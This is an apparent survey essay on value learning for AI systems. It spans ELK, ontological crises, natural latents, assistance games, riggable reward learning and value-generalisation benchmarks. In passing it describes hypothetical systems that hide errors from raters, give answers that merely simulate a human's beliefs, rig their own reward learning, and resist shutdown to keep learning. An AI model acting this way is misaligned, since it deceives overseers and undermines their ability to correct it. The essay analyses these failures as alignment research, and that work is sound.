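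They proved that at least one of these must happen whenever training on such ratings leads a system away from the best behaviour, as long as events fully determine what the rater sees. They also trained simulated assistants to install software for a rater who read only the log. In one task, the assistant could suppress error messages, so a failed installation left a blank log. Suspicion did help here, because a successful installation printed a message, so the rater could tell it apart from a blank log. The assistant stopped hiding its errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

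Even if developers knew the rater's beliefs exactly, they could not correct for what she can't see, because her rating of a clean-looking room reveals only a probability-weighted average of the values she places on a clean room and on hidden dirt. The suspicious rater's 0.9 fits her actual values, 1 for a clean room and 0 for hidden dirt, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. It also fits values of 0 for a clean room and 9 for hidden dirt, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. No number of further ratings would distinguish the two sets of values, and a robot that adopted the second would hide the dirt.

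Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity remains in some tasks and disappears in others. In four settings, they compared standard training with training that accounted for the rater's beliefs. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for beliefs found it in three settings. In one of those three, the ratings had left the values ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that, without ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, which is more encouraging than the results on discount factors. But their raters were simulations with known beliefs. With real people, developers would have to find out what each rater believes about events she didn't see, and she may have no belief about most of them.

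### Reporting what is so, or what a person would believe

Raters would need to guess less if they could ask the machine what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether developers can train a machine to answer truthfully. They imagine an automated vault that protects a diamond. One network, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

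To predict what the camera will show after that, the predictor must somehow represent the picture and the theft in its internal calculations. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully when people can't tell.

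Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching human category. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer.

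| What happened | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? | Included in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief took it and fooled the camera | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. More examples of the same kind don't help, because people can reliably label a case only if their beliefs about it are true, and the reporters agree in those cases. Extra cameras would let people label more cases, but a system that searches widely enough may find a way to fool the extra cameras too. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, just as the critic that relied on the user's beliefs predicted rewards better.

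Training may not produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that the reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already inferred what happened. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary greatly with the state without revealing where the diamond was.

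### When the thing people value doesn't exist

A direct translator needs something in the machine's model that corresponds to what the person values. Wentworth considers a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with thinking that they are. A machine that adopts her model of the world will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. If it uses a better model, nothing in that model will correspond to the ghosts' happiness, which is an input to her utility function. The concept of a tree is easier to translate because trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different way of thinking could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others.

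Machines that revise their own theories face a similar difficulty. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls it an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is a model of what exists. Suppose programmers give a machine the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal would then have no clear meaning.

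Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which mean the same under any theory. De Blanc rejects this, because the programmers care about the room and the machine might manipulate the readings. He looks instead for a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The new utility is then an average of the old utilities:

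U_new(s) = the sum over t of φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To find φ, his program also searches for a map in the opposite direction. The pair should let one translate a state from either model into the other, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back to get a nearly correct prediction. Both models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on a machine that models its world as a corridor of four squares and assigns utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to the other squares. The machine then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third, and it split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.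 If the machine had instead assigned utility 1 to only the third of the four squares, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, which is reasonable but less obviously right.

He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also always gives an answer, even when an error message would be more useful. Because φ assigns every new state to some mixture of old ones, a machine that gave up a theory with ghosts would have to treat each state of a ghostless world as one in which the ghosts are happy, unhappy, or a mixture of the two.

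People respond in different ways when they stop believing in something they cared about. Someone who looked after the family land to please her ancestors' spirits may stop when she no longer believes in them. She may continue for her children's sake, or decide that what mattered was honouring her ancestors' memory. The right translation of her old values depends on which of these responses she would endorse, so a rule that compares only the structure of her old and new theories can't determine it. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their own theories change.

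### Natural latents

Ghosts have no counterpart in a good model of the world, but happiness might. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a person can be sure that a latent variable in her model has a counterpart in a machine's. They assume that the person and the machine make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them in completely different ways. They call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

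- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose you roll a loaded die 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the rest. If you don't know how the die is loaded, many sixes in X₁ should make you expect many in X₂. If you know exactly how it is loaded, you learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so the loading mediates between them. You can also estimate the loading quite accurately from either half. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium works the same way for two separate portions of the gas.

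Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, any set of variables in the machine's model that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines Λ. We can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of what they have in common, and everything they have in common must pass through the variables that mediate between them. A neural network that predicts the die's rolls might contain nothing labelled "loading", but whatever links its predictions for the two halves must encode the loading.

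They also prove that no other variables come with this guarantee. The machine could use either half of the rolls as its mediating variable, since once you know one half, seeing it again tells you nothing new about the other. A variable that every possible machine must encode therefore has to be one we can work out from each half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both results allow for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

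If Helen's happiness were a natural latent, the machine would have to represent it in some form, and the worry about ghosts would not arise. But the theorem does not show where in the machine's model that representation is, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, since a human simulator can use a predictor that represents everything correctly.

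It is also unclear which observations to use. Suppose X₁ is Helen's face and X₂ is her voice. If she is a good actor, she can keep both cheerful while she is miserable, so we can't tell from either whether she is happy. We can only tell how happy she *seems*, which is the quantity Joan doesn't want a machine to maximise. Similarly, if the robot might be tampering with the camera, we can no longer tell from the picture whether the room is clean, so the redundancy condition fails in a case where we need it. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal explanation of the theorem, raised a similar concern about deception.

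Some things people value look more promising, such as whether Helen is alive. Here X₁ is whether she has a pulse and X₂ is whether she is breathing. Either one is nearly always enough to determine whether she is alive, and once we know she is alive, checking her pulse adds almost nothing to our ability to predict whether she is breathing. If so, a machine that predicts both and has a variable linking them would have to represent something close to whether she is alive. But that alone would give the machine little information about what Joan wants for her friend.

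### Dogs, gases and friendship

Nobody has yet shown that a concept such as happiness or friendship is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are physical or statistical, such as the gas and the die. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts will need more complicated structures built from several natural latents. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's report on his research programme, describes natural latents as a foothold and says that he and Lorell are still looking for the next one.

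*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this research for very rarely discussing things like friendship, loyalty or beauty. It proposes a list of concepts to analyze mathematically, from oranges and a dog called Fido to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet analyze them. One reader suggested adding honesty and gave the hard case of an ant trap, which makes ants carry home poison as if it were food. Few people would call the person who set it dishonest. Another reader replied that calling something dishonest already partly condemns it. If that is right, a machine could predict everything the trap does without needing to distinguish deception from dishonesty.

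Wentworth's programme rests on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more cautious version, in which minds may share a concept only if they are built and trained in similar ways. By analogy, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but octopuses, which have no backbone, look quite different.

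The essay's evidence comes from image-recognition programs. These classify ordinary photographs much as people do, but a change that people can barely see can make a program classify an apple as a toaster. Researchers greatly reduced the problem by training programs to give the same answer at several resolutions. To make the new programs classify an elephant as a dinosaur, researchers had to turn it green and add spikes, which also makes it look more like a dinosaur to people. The human-like concept therefore depended on a detail of the program's design. The essay leaves open whether the concept "good" is as fragile. A commenter more sympathetic to natural abstractions guessed that "good" is not one of them, though it might still be a natural concept for predicting people.

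Even small errors matter when a machine maximises a concept, as they did in the ranking of 1,000 plans. Abram Demski argues in a sequel to Wentworth's essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, that an approximation to people's values is almost never good enough to maximise unless it is very close.

Several studies from 2026 measured how far neural networks share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell had cited earlier work suggesting that networks largely converge on common internal representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours, even across image and text networks, but not about how close those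 neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of models and likewise found less agreement the more exactly it required their similarities to match. So two networks may agree that contentment is close to joy but not on how close, and a utility function that has to trade one against the other needs that distance.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, associate with abstract words. In one experiment, even the strongest models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.37, while people's answers correlated with each other's at about 0.92. This result is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which requires only that some function of the machine's variables gives the human variable, however differently the machine organises them. A model might predict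 Helen's moods perfectly and still associate "happy" with the wrong things when asked. Its answers about happiness would then be a poor guide to what it represents, and developers would have to find the right function some other way.

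## Treating human preferences as an unknown fact

Once developers freeze a reward model, new evidence no longer changes its scores, even if it rates a picture of a clean room as highly as a clean room. Some researchers would therefore give a machine no fixed valuation. Its goal would be whatever people value, which it would treat as an unknown fact and estimate from evidence, much as an astronomer estimates the distance to a star.

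Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarises the proposal in three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell contrasts this with the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it.

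### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned the idea into a formula. Let h be a complete history of what the machine does and observes, and let e be the evidence it has so far. The value of an action a is

value(a) = the sum over h of P(h | e, a) · [the sum over U of P(U | h) · U(h)]

P(h | e, a) is a forecast of what will happen if the machine does a. Each U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that it is the right one, given everything that happens in h. The machine scores each future by every candidate, weights the scores by both probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average score.

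Because P(U | h) depends on the whole history, the machine judges each future by what it would know by then. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask its programmers first. If it asks, it will do as they say and score 1 for the cake or 3 for the deaths, an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to kill three people, which has a 50% chance of being right and so is worth 1.5. It should therefore ask. But a machine that judged its later actions by today's even split would value the cake at 0.5 and the deaths at 1.5. Asking would then seem worth only 1, the average of the two, so it would kill three people without checking. Armstrong warns that designers can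 easily make this mistake without noticing.

### Paperclips and staples

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

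In their example, the human makes two items and the robot then makes many more. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, so a θ near 0 means that she wants staples. The robot initially regards every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It also assumes that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. She makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 1/3, and its average for θ drops from 1/2 to 1/6:

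| What the robot could make | Expected value at first | Expected value after seeing two staples |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 45 | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 15 |

Without watching her, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. If it waits, it is equally likely to see two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The first two outcomes each lead to a batch worth 75 and the third to one worth 50, so waiting is worth 66.7 on average. This answers the objection that a machine that averages over its uncertainty still has a fixed objective, the average. Russell agrees that this is true when nothing more can be learned, but the average is the wrong guide when more evidence may arrive.

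The robot can therefore correct its estimate of what the human wants as it would any other belief, whereas Yudkowsky argues that basic values can't be corrected this way. A wrong estimate of θ leads the robot to achieve less of what it is maximising. The robot also doesn't have to share the human's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but shouldn't want coffee itself.

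*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of value learning, compares two machines whose owner says "friendly" when pleased. A machine trained to earn the word will try to get the owner to say it as often as possible. A value learner treats the word only as a clue to what the owner values, so it has little reason to trick the owner into saying it. For the same reason, it may do things its owner would not call friendly if it thinks the values it has learned support them, which is welcome only if it has learned the right values.

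The human in turn has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose her θ is 0.49, and the robot expects her to make whatever is worth most to her at that moment. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 from what the robot makes. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching, but acting that way here would leave her worse off.

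### Who decides what counts as evidence

The robot could learn from two staples only because its designers had given it a rule for how θ affects what she makes. If the rule had been that she always makes what she likes least, the same two staples would have raised the robot's average for θ to 5/6. It would have made 90 paperclips and expected them to be worth 75, when they were worth about 15. The designers' rule is a normative assumption, and she can't correct it by making more staples.

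Dewey's formula has the same gap. Events can show that the forecast P(h | e, a) was wrong, but P(U | h) only specifies which utility function is right once a given history has happened, and no further observation can show that it is wrong. Armstrong acknowledges this. He defines a "moral fact" as whatever fact the agent's programmers built it to treat as relevant to its morality, and he takes no stand on whether there are other kinds of moral facts. If someone built a machine that decided whether to bake or kill by the phase of the moon, it would learn moral facts in Armstrong's sense by observing the moon.

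In an exchange printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell and Yudkowsky argued about how much this matters. Russell thinks that finding a good rule for learning values is real progress. He compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can guess, though someone can write down a method for finding it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what people value, but he doubts that anyone knows such a rule. The analogy also leaves out that square roots are easy to trust because anyone can check one by squaring it.

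### The parents and the shopkeepers

A machine that chooses its own evidence may choose it for the wrong reason. Suppose a council wants a machine to decide whether a meadow should become a park or a car park. The machine may ask one group of residents, and its designers tell it to treat the answer as what the town wants. A park is worth 6 if the group says "park", and a car park is worth 10 if the group says "car park". Parents will say "park" with probability 0.9, and shopkeepers with probability 0.2. The expected scores are:

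- Ask the parents: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4
- Ask the shopkeepers: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2

The machine asks the shopkeepers and follows Dewey's formula exactly, using a P(U | h) that depends on which group it happened to consult.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this fault precisely. A learning process is *unriggable* if the machine's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by probability, and *riggable* otherwise. The council's process is riggable because the average is 90% park and 10% car park if the machine asks the parents, but 20% park and 80% car park if it asks the shopkeepers.

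A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function R depends only on what the world is like. Write μ for a way the world might be. There must then be a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that, for every history h,

P(R | h) = the sum over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The machine's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but not which R is right.

To make the council's process uninfluenceable, the designers could treat the town's wishes as settled before the machine asks anyone, and each group's answer as a clue. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the town wants a park. Parents always say "park" if the town wants one, and half the time even if it doesn't. Shopkeepers always say "car park" if the town wants one, and three times in four even if it doesn't. Each group still says "park" as often as before, but the answers now mean something different:

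| Answer | Chance of this answer | Chance that the town wants a park, given the answer | Best choice and its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents say "park" | 0.9 | 8/9 | Park, 5.33 |
| Parents say "car park" | 0.1 | 0 | Car park, 10 |
| Shopkeepers say "park" | 0.2 | 1 | Park, 6 |
| Shopkeepers say "car park" | 0.8 | 3/4 | Park, 4.5 |

Asking the parents now gives an average score of 5.8. Asking the shopkeepers gives 4.8, the same as not asking, because the machine would build the park whatever they said. The first machine expected a score of 9.2 from building whatever the shopkeepers asked for, but if the town's wishes really do work this way, it gave the town only 3.2 on average.

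The chance that the town wants a park, averaged over the possible answers, stays at 80% whichever group the machine asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable in this way. The converse is true only in a looser sense. For any unriggable process, one can describe a larger set of possible worlds that yields the same forecasts, and an uninfluenceable process on that set with the same average reward function after every history. The same behaviour is then best under both processes.

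An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The machine will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Only an uninfluenceable process learns facts about the world, because only then is the answer independent of what the machine does. But the designers still choose P(R | μ), and even an arbitrary choice can be uninfluenceable, such as a rule that the town wants a park if the mayor was born on an even date.

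Riggable machines may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a child choosing between a career in banking, worth 10, and one in medicine, worth 1, who can ask either parent which to pursue. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable learner avoided them, stayed evenly split between the two reward functions and chose banking. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the reward function either parent would have given it. When the mother was certain to say "banker", another riggable learner went to ask her, even though it could already predict her answer and the detour reduced its reward.

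Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the machine's goal on what would have happened without it. A machine told to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour's time can write on the paper itself. It gains nothing from doing so if its goal is the reward that person *would* have written had nobody switched the machine on. This remedy works in theory, but they acknowledge that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". That requirement is awkward because learning preferences appealed to people partly as a way to avoid having to get everything right at the start.

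### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the town wants its meadow left alone, but the designers gave the machine only two hypotheses, that the town wants a park (80%) or a car park (20%). When work on the park begins, residents block the diggers. The machine assigns this a probability of one in a thousand if they want a park and one in ten if they want a car park. Its probability for the car park therefore rises to about 96%, and it sends the diggers back to build one. Residents block them again. The two likelihoods are now swapped, so the machine's probability for the park returns to exactly 80%. The probability that residents want the meadow left alone stays at zero, because it started there and Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

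A thoughtful engineer would notice that the probability of both protests was one in 10,000 under either hypothesis, and would suspect that the list of hypotheses was incomplete. A machine could do the same only if its designers had included a "something else" hypothesis and a rule for handling it.

Russell hopes that uncertainty will make such errors recoverable, because an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting a person decide is worth 6 on average if she knows the plan's true worth, because she will stop it only if it is bad.

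Yudkowsky objects that this deference lasts only while the machine has something left to learn from people. The 2022 essay gives the example of a machine with three theories of what people want: a universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people reach for the off switch, the machine can do better by its own standard if it resists, finds out their favourite colour, and then makes the paperclips.

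Russell replied that a machine could be so certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other theory a probability of zero. A sensible design would start from a weak prior, meaning initial probabilities spread widely over what people might want, and narrow it gradually. He added that the prior might leave out the true utility function but include one that is 0.1% different, meaning that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. They would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. He saw no problem with a machine whose only goal is to go on watching, if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to let them decide.

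Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. It could foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people can now state would settle on an average far from what they value.

Russell's figure of 99.9% measures how good the results are, so citing it assumes what is in dispute. The ranking of 1,000 plans was also right about 99% of them, but it still put a terrible one first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that the guarantee that such a robot will not leave people worse off depends on the "support and bias" of its prior, where the support is the set of utility functions with a probability above zero. A broader prior is less likely to exclude what people want, but it also includes more of the strange alternatives that fit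 their behaviour equally well, such as Clara's values with every sign reversed. Excluding those alternatives while keeping the true utility function requires some knowledge of what people value.

### Assistance games since 2025

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a solution to one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In the game, a Minecraft player has the plan of a house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help build it. The assistant earns a point for each correct change to the building and loses one for each wrong change. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong. The new method trains a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will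 do next, then uses these predictions to plan ahead.

With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of each house and cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

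This shows that a machine can act well under enormous uncertainty about a goal. It shows less about how to find out what people care about, because the researchers supplied the goal as a blueprint and could check the network's guesses against such blueprints throughout training. The assistant also depended on a model of how players behave. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people badly, and the most useful model combined planning with recordings of people playing.

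Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on that model. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the human wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives her shape a probability of 30%, and she places a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is just working on the task expects this move every time if she wants her shape and half the time if she wants the other. Its probability for her shape rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, with the same result. Whenever this robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, she cannot prevent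 it from completing that shape.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that she also wants to be understood. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants hers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of games a single move is then enough, whatever the robot believed beforehand. But people do not always act as teachers. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, whenever the human and the robot share a reward, a robot that takes a teaching human literally does better than one that reads lessons into the actions of a human who isn't teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do even when its model of them is wrong, which gives people more control over the outcome.

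In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn by playing repeatedly. These methods eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the proof requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what people want, and the paper shows that learning faces fundamental limits without this restriction. Russell lists the same difficulty among the open problems of his approach, noting that it might be easier for a machine to change people's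 preferences than to satisfy them.

Other researchers are trying to make a machine's starting beliefs less misleading. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and takes care to avoid her laptop, but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. A robot that treated everything she did as deliberate might conclude that she doesn't mind the mug passing near people. Their method detects which features of the task she neglected, discards what the robot had inferred about them, and asks her to choose between movements that differ only in those features. In simulations with few questions, it recovered her preferences up to 30.8% better than the standard approach. The method can modestly correct a bad prior, but only for features on the robot's list.

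Language models allow a machine to consider goals that nobody has listed as features. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to assistants that talk with a user whose intention they don't know. These assistants choose questions by how much the answers are likely to help. The designers prompt a language model to play the user in order to estimate what someone with a given intention would say. The rule linking what users say to what they want therefore comes from what that model has learned about people.

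## What models learn from examples of human preference

An assistant that uses a language model to interpret people depends on what the model learned from human examples, and a model can usually learn more than one lesson from the same examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran straight past it, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before.

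This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns an objective that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it later. The reward was correct, since the program earned it only by reaching the coin. But a program that looked for coins would have earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour it. The remedy here is easy, because developers can move the coin around during training. But they first have to notice the coincidence, and preferences contain far more coincidences than a video game does.

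### Which doctor to recommend

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. By chance, all of these doctors specialise in family medicine. If an assistant learns this coincidence instead of what she cares about, it will keep recommending family doctors, including some who explain nothing, rather than doctors in any specialty who explain things well.

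To find out which lesson language models learn, Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately created such coincidences. They used eleven deep values, such as avoiding harm, justice and tradition, which they describe in Frankfurt's terms as things people want to want. They paired these with 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal address, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow. In each test, a model reads a list of choices that an imaginary user made between AI agents, and then predicts the user's next choice. One of the tests works like this:

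| | One agent | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every example | Avoids harm and adapts to its users (the user chose this one) | Corrects past errors and never adapts |
| Test question | Avoids harm and never adapts | Corrects past errors and adapts to its users |

In the examples, the agents that avoid harm always adapt to users too, so either trait could explain the choices. In the test question, one agent avoids harm and the other adapts to users, so the model's prediction shows whether it has followed the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (adapting to users).

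The benchmark has 50 such pairings in each of eight settings, including healthcare, law and shopping, for a total of 400 combinations. For each combination, the models answered ten questions after seeing 5 examples, ten after 20 and ten after 40, or 12,000 questions in all. Picking at random would follow the value half the time. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, followed it only 30% of the time on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 40%, and GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest, at 23%.

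Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger models did no better. They compared five small models with larger versions from the same family, and the small model scored higher in three pairs. Explicitly telling the models to use the underlying value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept returning to the surface features in their written reasoning. Scores depended more on which value was being tested than on model size. The models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

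The score measures the assumptions about people that the models had before seeing any examples, so it does not establish that the models misunderstood the users. Suppose a model initially assigns a 30% probability to a user choosing by harm and 70% to her choosing by adaptability. Every example is equally probable under both explanations, so after 40 examples the odds are still 30 to 70. The results fit this account, since the average score was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly suggest that they are testing tendencies the models acquired from their training data.

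Those expectations may be reasonable. Someone who has picked an adaptive agent 40 times in a row may just like adaptive agents, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that deep values don't always guide choices. In three checks they ran with people, participants could tell deep values from shallow preferences, predicted a user's choice correctly 91% of the time when they knew which value she preferred, and matched options to their descriptions 98% of the time. But none of these participants had to infer the value from examples, as the models did. Without a human score on that task, we can't say that 30% is worse than a good judge of character would do.

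The 33% is harder to excuse, because a model told to go by the value has only one right answer. The models did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options stood for, so they seem to have had trouble working out what value the examples had in common. That is a lack of skill, and models have improved quickly since the nine tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores may be a poor guide to current models. But more skill wouldn't help a model without the instruction to go by the value, because nothing in the examples favours one theory over the other. A single choice between a harm-avoiding agent that never adapts and an adaptive one that corrects errors would teach it more than another 40 examples like the existing ones.

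### Training on one value moves others

The Deep Value Benchmark puts its examples in a prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, instead trained models on examples of a single value and examined how this affected the models' other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 49 of these values, one at a time. They trained on each value in two ways, using either 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response clearly fitted the value better or synthetic responses that followed the value.

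The researchers tested every trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training on kindness raises this rate to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, and the spill-over from kindness to honesty is 0.5. If the training instead lowers the rate to 30%, it halves the rate, and the spill-over is −0.5.

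Liu and colleagues then asked whether the spill-over could be predicted before training. They found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how strong the spill-over between them would be. They measured similarity with a program that compares the meanings of sentences, and its correlation with the actual spill-over was 0.05, where 1 would mean that the two always put pairs of values in the same order and 0 that they are unrelated.

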